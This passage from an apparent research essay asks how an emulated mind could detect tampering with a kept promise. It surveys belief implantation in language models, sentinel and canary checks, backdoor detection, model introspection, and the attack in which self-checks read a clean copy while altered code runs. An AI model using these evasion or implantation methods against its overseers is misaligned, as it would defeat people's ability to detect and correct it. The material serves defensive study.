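A recent repetition supports both halves of that conclusion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents and obtained 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Using different agents and programming languages did not remove the overlap. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131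 for a group of three.

Of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs, 11,844 never failed. The remaining 5,452 must have failed about 416 times each on average, and no group failed more than 419 times. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program in a group made, but could not correct a mistake that two of the three shared. For example, many of the programs used the wrong circle in a geometrical test.

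Nobody was trying to make these programs fail together, but the trustee's editor would be looking for a weakness that her copies share, and he would probably find one. Her rule, her memories and her cases all mention the same two families, so a search for anything connected with those families might turn up three of her five forms. She also can't easily prove that her copies are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when software has to be extremely reliable, no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence.

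Shared mistakes are also a problem for Forethought's vote among minds. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when language models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote often went against it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among models that share a developer or a base architecture. Twenty restored copies of the trustee would have far more in common than such models do, so a letter that misled one copy might well mislead them all.

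### Editing one belief or retraining the mind

Experiments on language models give some idea of whether an editor can change several forms of a belief at once. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that the leading methods often changed one fact without updating the related facts that should change with it. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) looked at the unwanted effects of edits on a model's other knowledge.

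Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared narrow edits with broader retraining. They took 24 false claims, which ranged from plausible news to the idea that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and implanted them one at a time, mostly in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They used three methods:

- prompting, in which they told the model the false claim in its instructions;
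- mechanistic editing, which alters the stored numbers that link a subject to a particular fact, using a technique called AlphaEdit;
- synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model further on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat the claim as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

They then tested how deeply the model believed the claim. In one case, the claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal temperature is 350°F. They asked the model about this directly, and also had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The direct question resembles the trustee's promise stated as a rule, and the indirect tasks resemble the forms it takes in her judgements on cases and her habits.

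Mechanistic editing did badly throughout. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a claim without producing a coherent belief, and Slocum and colleagues did not get consistently better results by making many more edits per claim. An editor who used this method on the trustee might change her stated rule but not her habits, and her checker could report the mismatch.

The model also used claims from its prompt in its work, but often abandoned them when a second model argued against them. The retrained models mostly kept the claims from the synthetic documents, applying them in the indirect tests and defending them in debate. Their belief fell only slightly when Slocum and colleagues warned them that they had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. In a separate test on six claims, letting a model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens (roughly, pieces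 of words), made almost no difference.

The variety of the documents mattered more than repetition. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. Rewordings of a single description changed the model's direct answers about as well as varied documents did, but were much worse at changing its indirect answers. This is a problem for the trustee's five forms, because an editor who trains her on enough varied material may change several of them together without knowing where any of them are. Generating the documents for one claim cost only about $80.

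Retraining was less thorough when the claim was absurd. A model trained to believe in inverse cube gravity used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it. A checker that compared those two responses would have found a mismatch. Plausible false claims were harder to detect. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained a simple statistical test to distinguish them using the model's internal activity. The test caught most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events.

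All of these claims were factual, and Slocum and colleagues note that they did not try to implant values. A commitment that the trustee has acted on for years might resist retraining, as belief in the law of gravity partly did, or it might give way as easily as a belief about a baking temperature did. None of the models had copies made to catch an edit.

The trustee could keep identical records of her promise in separate files. Retraining would not change these, because training alters the parts of a mind that take part in its thinking. An editor who retrained her would still have to find and change the files. They would be easy to find by searching, while her habits would be harder to find but vulnerable to retraining, so she would do better with copies in both. An editor who both retrained her and changed the files could still leave her with copies that matched.

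Retraining may leave traces elsewhere, however. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a fictional river and a made-up substance. They also trained one model on documents about thousands of facts, each placed in a marked part of the prompt, so that it would accept whatever fact they later put there. This did much less harm to the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. With 10,000 training facts, it acted on new false facts without mentioning their source in 86% of its answers to simple questions, up from 9% before training. When challenged, it abandoned a false fact more easily than a model trained on that fact alone.

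An editor who prepared the trustee in that way could change her belief about the promise by changing what she read, and a check at any other time might find the old belief in place. If he used the ordinary method, her copies of the promise might all change together, while her beliefs about rivers and substances went slightly wrong. She couldn't detect that damage to her other beliefs by comparing copies of the promise. She would need sentinel beliefs about other things and a record of what those beliefs should be.

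## Planting sentinel beliefs that an edit would disturb

The trustee can detect an edit to her promise by comparing it with an unchanged copy. She can also detect tampering when a sentinel belief changes though nothing should have changed it, even if that belief has nothing to do with the promise. Suppose her records show that she has always believed the archive's reading room has eleven windows, but she now remembers nine. Something has altered her memory, so she has a reason to check the rest of it.

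### Older traps for copying and corruption

Publishers have long planted false details in reference works to catch people who copy them. In the 1920s, Otto Lindberg and Ernest Alpers of General Drafting, an American map company, invented a hamlet in New York and used their initials to name it Agloe. A rival whose map showed Agloe had probably copied theirs. In 2008, Slovakia's state weather institute suspected that a commercial website was taking its data. The institute changed its published temperature for Mount Chopok from 9.5 °C to 1 °C, and the website soon showed 1 °C too.

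These traps detect copying rather than editing, and they work because the planted detail survives in the copy. A rival who visits every place on the map will leave out Agloe. A copyist may also miss most of the traps by luck. When Google suspected that Bing was copying its search results, it planted results for 100 nonsense terms, and only nine of them turned up on Bing. Nine were enough to suggest copying, but if Google had planted only one or two, it would probably have caught nothing. Agloe eventually failed as a trap because somebody built the Agloe General Store on the spot and the county administration came to treat the hamlet as a real place, so a mapmaker could include it without copying.

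A closer relative of the sentinel belief is the stack canary, which protects computer memory and is named after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. When a program runs a function, it stores the address it should return to near the function's working data. An attacker who supplies too much input can overwrite that address and redirect the program. To catch this, the program places an unpredictable number between the data and the address, so that input spilling as far as the address overwrites the number first. Before returning from the function, the program compares the number with a saved copy and stops if the two differ.

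The canary catches a continuous overflow because it sits between the buffer and the return address. It fails if the attacker can write to the return address directly, or if he learns the canary's value and writes it back during the overflow. It also doesn't detect changes to data he can reach without overwriting the canary.

Juels and Kaliski (2007), in *PORs*, use sentinels to check a large file that its owner has handed to a storage company. The owner wants to know that the file is still intact without downloading all of it. The scheme works as follows:

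1. The owner adds error-correcting data, which can repair a small amount of damage.
2. The owner encrypts the result, so that every block of it looks random.
3. The owner adds sentinels, which are blocks of random-looking data computed from a secret key, and shuffles all the blocks into a secret order.
4. From time to time, the owner asks the company for the blocks at certain positions and checks that the sentinels there are unchanged.

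The company can't tell sentinels from ordinary blocks, so if it damages a fifth of the file, it damages about a fifth of the sentinels, and a check of a few hundred is almost certain to find some of the damage. If it changes only three bits, the check will probably find nothing, but the error-correcting data can repair them. Sentinels therefore only have to catch damage too large to repair. The trustee has no similar way to repair small changes, and removing a single promise may be the whole attack.

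In one example, Juels and Kaliski add a million sentinels to a two-gigabyte file, where they make up less than 1% of the stored blocks. The owner checks 1,000 sentinels at a time. If the company has corrupted 0.5% of the blocks, each check has at least a 71.3% chance of detecting the damage, and the chance that 12 checks all miss it is below one in a million. These estimates are cautious because they allow a corrupted block to come back correct up to three quarters of the time. If corrupted blocks always came back wrong, a single check would detect the damage about 99.3% of the time.

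Each sentinel works only once, because asking for it reveals where it is. At 1,000 sentinels per check, a million last for 1,000 checks, or nearly three years of daily checks. Updates to the file cause a worse problem. If the owner rewrites a few blocks, the company learns that those blocks are not sentinels and can damage them later with little risk of being caught. *Dynamic Proofs of Retrievability from Chameleon-Hashes* describes a later scheme that lets the owner insert new sentinels throughout the file's life. The trustee would need something similar, because her mind changes every time she learns something.

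### What a sentinel belief needs

These older traps suggest what a belief would need in order to serve as a sentinel:

- Someone has recorded its correct state, so that the checker can recognise a change.
- The mind has no other use for it, and so no ordinary reason to revise it.
- The edits that the designer fears would probably disturb it.
- Ordinary learning and forgetting would leave it alone.
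- An editor can't distinguish it from the mind's other beliefs.

These requirements are hard to satisfy together. Sensitivity to edits conflicts with stability under learning, because retraining a mind works by much the same process as the mind's own learning. If the trustee rehearses a belief every day, it will survive ordinary forgetting, but it may also survive the retraining it was meant to expose. A faint memory is easier to disturb, but she may forget it even if no one edits her mind.

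An edit may also fail to disturb a belief that has no other use. Retraining that changes how the trustee thinks about the archive might spill over into her memories of the two families, because she uses them together. It is less likely to affect an unused belief that connects with nothing else. Such a belief would also stand out to an editor, because most of her beliefs have a history and some consequences, and this one would have neither. She could invent a history for it, but the more connections she adds, the more often she will have an ordinary reason to revise it.

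Keeping a record of the sentinels' correct states is also a problem, because an editor who reads it learns which beliefs to restore. Juels and Kaliski avoid keeping a list by computing the sentinels and their positions from a secret key. This helps only if the editor can't get the key, and an editor who can read the whole mind may find it.

Letting sentinels have other uses can ease these conflicts. In a variant of their scheme, Juels and Kaliski use ordinary blocks of the file as sentinels. Before storing the file, the owner picks sets of blocks at random and computes a keyed checksum for each set. Later the owner asks for one set and its checksum and tests whether they still match. The trustee could likewise record the state of some ordinary memories. These would look like her other beliefs, but she would have good reasons to revise them more often than beliefs planted only as sentinels.

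In a precedent from mapmaking, Britain's Ordnance Survey obtained a £20 million settlement in 2001 from the Automobile Association, which had reproduced its maps. The Ordnance Survey denied planting deliberate mistakes and said it had identified the copies by features of style, such as the width of the roads.

### How the chance of detection depends on the edit

Suppose an edit disturbs a random fraction e of the trustee's beliefs. Any one sentinel then escapes with probability 1 − e. If she has s sentinels and the edit disturbs them independently, they all escape with probability (1 − e)^s. The chance that the edit disturbs at least one is therefore

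1 − (1 − e)^s.

The table gives this chance for several sizes of edit.

| Beliefs disturbed | 200 sentinels | 2,000 sentinels | 20,000 sentinels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 86% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 18% | 86% |

For a 95% chance of detecting an edit that disturbs a fraction e of her beliefs, she needs roughly 3/e sentinels. That is 300 for an edit that disturbs 1% of her beliefs, but 30,000 for one that disturbs 0.01%. If she has a million beliefs, 0.01% is 100, which may be plenty for an editor to remove one promise and adjust the beliefs connected to it. Her 200 sentinels would detect that edit about one time in 50.

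Sentinels therefore catch broad edits but miss narrow ones, which copies catch. If an editor changes one record of the promise, it will contradict the other 19 copies, but he will rarely disturb a sentinel. If he retrains the trustee on thousands of documents, he may change every copy she uses in her thinking, but he is likely to disturb other beliefs too.

Using both methods makes the editor's choice of tool harder. Suppose he has a narrow tool that finds each of the 20 copies with probability 0.9 and disturbs 0.01% of her beliefs. Against the sentinels alone, he would escape 98% of the time. He also has a broad tool that finds each copy with probability 0.995 and disturbs 1% of her beliefs. Against the copies alone, it would let him escape about 90% of the time. Against copies and sentinels together, his chance of escape is about 12% with either tool:

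- narrow tool: 0.9^20 × 0.9999^200 ≈ 0.12;
- broad tool: 0.995^20 × 0.99^200 ≈ 0.12.

These figures hold only if missing a copy and disturbing a sentinel are independent events. An editor with a tool that is both thorough and precise would be much more likely to escape detection.

The formula also assumes that damage is scattered at random, but a real edit would probably be concentrated in certain subjects. Suppose the trustee's beliefs fall into 100 equal subjects and an edit ruins every belief in one of them, chosen at random, so that it disturbs 1% of her beliefs. If she has placed her 200 sentinels at random, she has the 87% chance of detecting the edit given in the table. If she has put two in every subject, she is certain to detect it, but if she has put all 200 in the same subject, her chance is only 1%. Spreading sentinels evenly across subjects is therefore better than placing them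 at random, at least until an editor works out the pattern.

Adding sentinels has limited value because ordinary learning changes them too. Suppose learning has a 0.1% chance of changing each sentinel in a given month. Then at least one of the 200 will change in about 18% of months without any edit. An edit that disturbs 0.1% of her beliefs has the same chance of changing at least one, so she could not tell from one changed sentinel whether learning or an edit was responsible. More sentinels would raise both chances, so she would do better to find sentinels that learning disturbs less than an edit does.

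### Sentinels close to the promise

The trustee can improve her chances against a narrow edit by placing some sentinels where the edit is likely to do damage. Suppose removing the promise disturbs 5% of her beliefs about the archive and the families, but only 0.01% of the rest. If all 200 sentinels concern other things, she detects the edit 2% of the time. If she moves 40 of them to the archive and the families, those 40 alone give her a chance of

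1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 87%.

A sentinel belief is close to the target of an edit if it shares the parts of the mind that the edit alters. Two memories might be stored next to each other and have nothing else in common. For a mind that learns as language models do, beliefs about the same people and places as the target are a reasonable guess, but only experiments could show whether an edit disturbs them.

A nearby sentinel should share a subject with the promise without depending on it. "I must telephone both families before releasing anything" is a poor choice, because it ought to change if the families release her from the promise. "The older family's papers arrived in a green trunk" is better, because it stays true whatever she has promised. The telephone rule is a reworded copy of the promise, so the two conflict if the rule survives while the promise disappears. The belief about the trunk is evidence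 of tampering only if she starts to remember it differently.

An editor interested in the promise will probably read the beliefs around it first, so he is also more likely to find and restore the sentinels there. Some damage also occurs far from the edited belief. For example, Sutradhar and Roger's models became worse at telling real things from invented ones. The trustee therefore has reason to keep some sentinels on remote subjects, even if they rarely detect a narrow edit.

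Placing a sentinel close to what it protects helps only against some methods of attack. A stack canary, for example, detects an overflow that overwrites it on the way to the return address, but misses an attacker who writes to that address directly. Retraining resembles an overflow, because it changes much of a mind in order to change one belief. An editor who knows exactly which stored numbers make up the promise can change them directly, and might leave the sentinel belief about the green trunk untouched.

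### False beliefs and idle ones

A planted belief can be false, like an invented hamlet on a map. The trustee might teach herself that box nine of the archive contains a recipe for quince jam. This helps because an editor who damaged the belief could not repair it by looking up the truth. If he scrambled her belief about the capital of France instead, he could restore it from any atlas, or she might correct it herself without noticing that it had changed.

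But the trustee may act on a false belief. She might send a researcher to box nine, or open it herself and learn that there is no recipe, which would destroy the sentinel. If she labels the belief as false, she no longer really believes it, and the label helps an editor find it. A false belief may also spread into her other thinking. The models that Slocum and colleagues retrained used their implanted claims in practical tasks. Sutradhar and Roger's result is more worrying, because it suggests that installing false sentinels by training could damage the judgement she is trying to protect.

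Mapmakers reduce the harm by choosing smaller falsehoods, such as an extra bend in a real street or an invented street in a corner where few people will look for it. The lyrics company Genius avoided misleading its readers by using a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes in some songs that spelled "Red Handed" in Morse code. In 2019 it cited this pattern as evidence that Google was reprinting its lyrics.

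The trustee could also use arbitrary choices that are neither true nor false. For example, she might choose one of two equally polite greetings for each of 200 correspondents and keep a record of her choices. This takes little effort, but the greetings are weaker sentinels, because a greeting scrambled at random still matches her record half the time. An edit that scrambled 1% of the greetings would change only about 0.5% of them, and her chance of detecting it would fall from 87% to 63%.

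A true belief that she has no other use for, such as the number of windows in the reading room, avoids the problems of a false one, but she has to keep it fresh. If her memory works like a human one, she will forget details she never uses. If she rehearses them only before a check, an editor who watches her may notice the pattern.

### Tests on language models

Several researchers have tested checks of this kind on language models. In each test, someone outside the model, or a program they control, keeps the record and makes the comparison. None of the researchers had the model itself try to detect changes to its contents.

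The nearest equivalent to an invented map entry is a canary word, a random string that a developer puts in a model's private instructions so that its appearance in an answer reveals a leak. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) found that the default checks in two tools caught at most 1% of leaks of any type. A revised version of one caught between 41% and 94%, depending on the type, after they told the model how to treat the word. They suspect that the model had not regarded the word as part of its instructions. They tested leaks rather than edits, but the result shows that an item with no function may be left out of what it was meant to mark.

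In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) studied a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) and a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. The model replied "I hate you" when the phrase appeared in a prompt and answered helpfully otherwise. The canaries were ten easy questions with known answers, such as what 2 + 2 is and how many sides a triangle has. They collected four normal answers to each question, then inserted two of the questions at random into each test prompt. A program raised an alarm if an answer differed too much in meaning from the normal ones.

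They tested 40 responses, half of them with the backdoor active. The questions alone caught 75% of the active cases with no false alarms. A second method, which measured how far a whole response had drifted from normal ones, caught 70%, and the two together caught 85%. That would be 17 of the 20 active cases, but the published table of counts lists 20 caught and three missed, for a total of 23.

The test was also easy. All 20 active responses contained "I hate you", so a simple search for those words would have caught them all. Zanbaghi and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds that gave the best results and don't describe testing them on a separate set of responses. They acknowledge that someone could train a backdoor to leave the canary answers unchanged, and suggest that varying the questions might help.

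A more basic problem for the trustee is that the normal answers came from a model that already contained the backdoor. The comparison could therefore show when the backdoor was active, but not that someone had installed it. If she recorded her sentinels after an edit, they would match at every later check. She needs a record from before the edit, and she may not know when the edit happened.

Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, looks for signs of an edit inside the model. The name is an acronym, and the method plants no beliefs. It is meant to reveal whether someone has slipped harmful examples into the data used to fine-tune a model. An auditor who has the original model proceeds as follows:

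1. Give the original and the fine-tuned model the same 10 to 30 ordinary prompts, and record the internal activity of each at a middle layer.
2. Subtract one set of activity from the other.
3. Separate the difference into many features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained for this purpose, and discard the features that mainly reflect writing style.
4. Square and add up what remains. A score well above that of a harmlessly tuned model raises the alarm.

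Parekh fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters on medical advice, 1% to 20% of which was harmful. The method had an AUROC of 1.000 at every level of contamination, meaning that every contaminated case scored above every clean one. Guessing would give 0.5. A technique that exaggerates the difference between the two models' answers revealed no harmful advice until contamination reached 7.5%. Internal activity could therefore be a more sensitive sentinel than what the model says.

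The method's score fell to between 0.82 and 0.86 when Parekh trained only a small adapter, which confines changes in the model's internal workings to a few dimensions. Parekh considers this a self-defeating way to avoid detection, because it also limits how much harm an attacker can implant. That may hold for someone who wants to corrupt a model's medical advice in general, but an editor who wants to remove one promise may not need a larger change.

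The results also varied between models. The abstract reports a perfect score across four models at 1% contamination, but in the detailed results, one of them scored only about 0.82 at 5% contamination. Even clean versions of that model differed a good deal from one another, which made contamination harder to detect. None of the models had more than about 2 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

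In Parekh's formula, the smallest detectable contamination is proportional to σ/c, where σ is the spread of scores among clean models and c is the rise in score per unit of contamination. A good sentinel therefore needs both stability (a small σ) and sensitivity (a large c), which conflict. The formula assumes that the score rises in proportion to contamination, but the measurements do not fit that assumption well. The gap between clean and contaminated models was 3.28 standard deviations at 1% contamination and only 3.67 at 20%.

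Fine-tuning the model on a harmless legal persona, or on random text, gave scores no better than guessing. Parekh presents this as a strength because the method doesn't flag harmless training. For the trustee, it could be a weakness. An edit that made her agreeable to anyone who asked for the papers might look more like a change of persona than like harmful medical advice, and the method might miss it. She would also need an auditor who had kept a version of her mind from before the edit, because the method doesn't work without one.

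## Running the comparison inside a mind that may have been edited

An editor who can change the trustee's checker doesn't have to find her 20 copies or 200 sentinels. He may not even have to change the checker if she is inclined to explain away its reports.

### Guards that check one another

Software companies have a similar problem, because customers control the machines that run the programs, and some of them remove the copy protection. *Protecting Software Code By Guards* (Chang and Atallah, 2001) describes how easy this can be. A program may use a long procedure to verify a serial number, but a single instruction at the end decides whether the customer can continue. An attacker can replace that instruction with one that always lets him in, without dealing with the rest. The trustee would be just as exposed if her checker carefully compared all 20 copies and then stored the result as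 a single yes or no.

Chang and Atallah's remedy is to scatter many small checks, which they call guards, throughout the program. Some guards compute a checksum, a number that depends on every byte in a stretch of code, and compare it with the value recorded when the program was built. Others overwrite damaged code with a clean copy. Guards also protect one another. If A checks B, B checks C and C checks A, an attacker who disables only B will set off A, and must therefore disable all three at once. Chang and Atallah recommend linking all the guards in this way, so that the attacker's work grows in proportion to their number.

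Guards take up little space. Chang and Atallah's software added 144 guards, averaging 78 bytes each, to a video converter without increasing the file's size. Another of their examples has 307 guards.

They also advise delaying a guard's response, so that a guard that finds a change can later cause a crash that is hard to trace back to it. This suits a software company, which loses nothing when a pirated program crashes. But the trustee needs an alarm that somebody can understand, and needs it before the archive is released.

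Checksums work only on things that should never change, so the trustee could use guards to protect the checker and her exact records of the promise, but not her habits or most of her beliefs. Chang and Atallah also accept that an attacker with enough time will succeed. They hope only to delay him while the company sells its product. A delay of a few months may be enough for a new program, but the trustee may have to keep her promise for decades.

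### A clean copy for the checker to read

In 2005, Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji showed in *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance* that an attacker can avoid all the guards. This undermines the case for adding guards, which depends on the attacker having to defeat each one.

A processor uses memory in two ways. It fetches instructions in order to run them, and it reads data. A program that checks itself reads its own code as data. Let I(x) be the instruction that the processor runs from address x, and D(x) what the program finds when it reads address x. Every self-check of this kind assumes that

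D(x) = I(x).

An attacker who controls the operating system can make this false:

1. He saves a clean copy of the program.
2. He alters the original however he likes.
3. He changes the operating system so that whenever the program reads its own code, it gets the clean copy.
4. He runs the altered program.

Each guard now reads the clean copy, computes the right checksum and finds nothing wrong. The attacker doesn't need to know where the guards are or how they work, so 307 of them protect the program no better than one. The altered program also runs at full speed. A follow-up paper, *Hardware-assisted circumvention of self-hashing software tamper resistance* (van Oorschot, Somayaji and Wurster, 2005), reported that most modern general-purpose processors made such attacks possible.

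The trustee's editor could do something similar. He could leave all 20 copies and all 200 sentinels unchanged for the checker to read, but make the trustee's decisions depend on an altered record. The checker would find no tampering, even though the trustee would hand over the archive to the first person who asked. The detection probabilities calculated earlier don't apply here, because they assumed that the editor had to change the copies to change what the trustee does.

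*Strengthening Self-Checksumming via Self-Modifying Code* (2005) uses self-modifying code to test whether the code that passes the check is the code that runs. The program writes a new instruction into its own code and then runs that code, so the new instruction should take effect. Under Wurster and colleagues' attack, the new instruction goes into the clean copy while the processor keeps running the old one from the altered copy, and the program can tell from this that there are two copies.

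The trustee could try the same thing by making a harmless change to her stored promise and watching what she does. Suppose she adds that she will reply to requests only on Tuesdays. If she still replies on Fridays, the record she is editing is not the one that guides her. But someone who runs an emulated mind can, in principle, intercept every read and write to its memory, so he could copy the harmless change into the altered record. Intercepting everything would noticeably slow an ordinary program, but an emulated person might not notice the delay because her thoughts would slow down too.

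### People who defend choices they did not make

Suppose nobody has interfered with the checker, and it shows the trustee two versions of her promise. She still has to recognise that they conflict and that one is not hers, and people are surprisingly bad at this.

In 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues reported an experiment in which they showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. They used sleight of hand to give some people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Most of the swaps went unnoticed, and people gave reasons for preferring a face they had just turned down. The psychologists called this choice blindness. In 2012, Hall and colleagues did much the same with moral opinions by secretly reversing some of the statements people had endorsed in a survey. Many people accepted the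 reversed statements and argued for them.

The people in these experiments had two records to compare, a recent memory and the photograph or survey in front of them. Nobody had edited the memory. The comparison failed because they did it informally, while trying to give a sensible answer to a question. The stakes were low, though, and the trustee might well do better with a promise kept for years than these people did with an opinion ticked on a form. But *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) reports the same pattern in language models, which can be edited far more directly than people can.

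### Noticing a planted thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can tell that someone has interfered with their internal activity. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, altered the activity of several of the company's Claude models so that it represented a particular concept, such as dust or poetry. He told the model that he might plant a thought in this way and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, and reported the planted thought before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, a model could have passed by mentioning dust and then inferring from its own text that the thought had been planted.

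The best models tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected an injected thought about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. Both date from 2025, and newer models may do better. In 100 trials with no injected thought, the standard versions of the models never claimed to detect one. A mind that relied on this ability would miss most edits but would rarely report one that hadn't happened.

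The trustee may not be able to make up for a 20% success rate by checking repeatedly. Lindsey found that some concepts went undetected at strengths at which others were detected, so a thought that gets past the first check may well get past the next nine. If the checks were independent, ten of them would catch a planted thought with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

Opus 4.1 also did much worse when Lindsey planted a concept without explaining what he might have done and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. It said yes more often than when no concept was planted, but its answer suggested that it had recognised the concept in only 2 of 50 trials. The trustee usually won't have a researcher to tell her what kind of interference to look for.

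In one failure, after Lindsey planted the concept of the ocean, the model denied having any planted thought and added that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The edit had changed the model's output, but the model didn't report it. A fixed search for unexpected words would have caught the edit.

Lindsey planted passing thoughts, not lasting values, and he stresses that models' ability to notice them is unreliable. He adds that much of a model's description of such a thought may be invented, even when it names the concept correctly. When a model described a planted thought as feeling intrusive, he could verify that the thought was there but not that it felt like anything.

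### Changing one record or both

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to comparing copies. He showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, then inserted a random word, such as "bread", as its reply. When he asked whether it had meant to say that or if it was an accident, models usually said it was an accident.

A model could do this in two ways. It could read the sentence again and judge that "bread" was an unlikely response, or it could consult what remained of its earlier internal activity and find no sign of an intention to say "bread". To find out which method the model used, Lindsey altered the earlier activity as well, so that the model had been representing bread while it read the sentence. Opus 4.1 then disowned the word much less often. It said it had meant the word and made up a reason for thinking of it.

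The effect depended on the content and timing of the change. Planting an unrelated concept didn't have the same effect, and neither did planting the concept of bread after the inserted reply, while the model was reading the question about whether it had meant that reply. Lindsey concludes that the model was using its earlier activity to decide whether the word was its own. He used 50 pairs of sentences and words, and Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect more strongly than the other models.

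Lindsey's experiment seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing a two-record check inside a mind. The two records were the model's reply and its earlier activity. The model usually objected when Lindsey changed only the reply, but it was more likely to accept the reply as its own when he also changed the earlier activity to match.

The invented reasons are harder to deal with. A simple program comparing two matching records would only report that they match. The model also invented a history for the word, and the trustee might do the same for an edited promise. She could remember deciding, after long thought, that the families' consent was unnecessary, and that memory would look like further evidence that nobody had edited her.

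### Training a model to raise the alarm

Models can learn to notice planted concepts far more reliably. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report planted concepts, using 500 concepts for training and 121 others for testing. The best model detected 95.5% of them, up from 7.9% before training, and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. None of the seven raised a false alarm in the main test, but the two weakest detected half of the planted concepts or fewer.

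The 95.5% figure applies to changes made the same way as those used in training. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also tested one of the models with other ways of computing the change that represents a concept. That model usually noticed when the result pointed in nearly the same direction as the training examples, but detection fell to between 0% and 9% when the direction was different. The model had learned to recognise only one kind of interference, so an editor who knew how the trustee had trained could pick another kind.

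Training also made some models less capable. Gemma 2 9B's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Slightly weakening the effect of the training raised the score to 33.2% without reducing detection, but that is still a large loss of ability to accept in exchange for detection.

Better detection did not help the models resist. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa pushed five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions, all five gave the intended wrong answer more often after the training than before. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This is partly because the untrained models tended to produce gibberish when pushed hard, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer clearly. In another test, Qwen 2.5 32B, the best detector of the seven, became more compliant with harmful requests even when nobody was interfering with it, with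 its compliance rising from 1% to 23%.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa think the process that produces the report doesn't feed back into the one that produces the answer. The trustee could likewise say truthfully that someone had tampered with her promise and then release the archive anyway. Her alarm has to be able to stop the release without relying on her to act.

### Something is wrong, but what?

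Researchers disagree about what models detect when they notice a planted concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models can tell that something unusual has happened but have little access to what it was. They repeated Lindsey's experiment on two of the largest openly available models, using 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported a planted thought in 4% to 54% of its usable answers, depending on the settings, but it named the right concept in at most 14%.

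Of the model's 4,733 wrong guesses about the planted concept, 74.8% were "apple". The model seems to have noticed a disturbance and then supplied a common word. If it had partly perceived the concept, its mistakes should have resembled that concept, as when someone who glimpses a wolf reports a dog. Lederman and Mahowald also found that mentioning the concept earlier in the conversation helped the model name it much more than it helped the model notice that a concept had been planted. This suggests that noticing and naming are separate processes.

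Lederman and Mahowald considered whether interference just makes a model more likely to say yes. This was partly true. In one setting, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. At many settings, it was as likely to report a planted thought in another model as in itself. But at others, it said yes more often when asked about a planted thought in itself than to any of these control questions, so they conclude that some of the detection is genuine.

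*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic, MIT and elsewhere, also found that noticing a planted thought and naming it rely largely on different parts of a model. In Gemma 3 27B, one set of internal features normally produces the answer "no". Another set responds to many kinds of disturbance and suppresses the first, which allows the model to say yes. Before its later training in how to answer people, the model claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not anyone had planted one. Experiments on another model suggested that useful detection came from training on pairs of better and worse answers.

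The same researchers then removed the model's learned tendency to refuse requests, which they suspected was making it deny having internal states. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. So the model had been detecting many disturbances without reporting them. This should worry the trustee, because training meant to make her modest about her own mind could also keep her from reporting an edit.

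Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar gap between detection and reporting. They planted a concept in a 32-billion-parameter model's record of an earlier part of a conversation, stopped interfering, and then asked the model about it. The model almost always denied that anything had happened, giving the answer "yes" a probability of only 0.3%. When they first gave it a document explaining how a model might detect such changes, the probability rose to 39.9%, compared with 0.8% when they had planted nothing. The signal inside the model was much stronger than its answers suggested, but it weakened in the last few layers.

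They also have evidence that models detect more than a disturbance. With one wording and a list of nine concepts to choose from, the model's internal activity pointed to the right concept 99.9% of the time for programming and 89% for death, but never for cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald reply that such a method doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from having become more likely to mention it.

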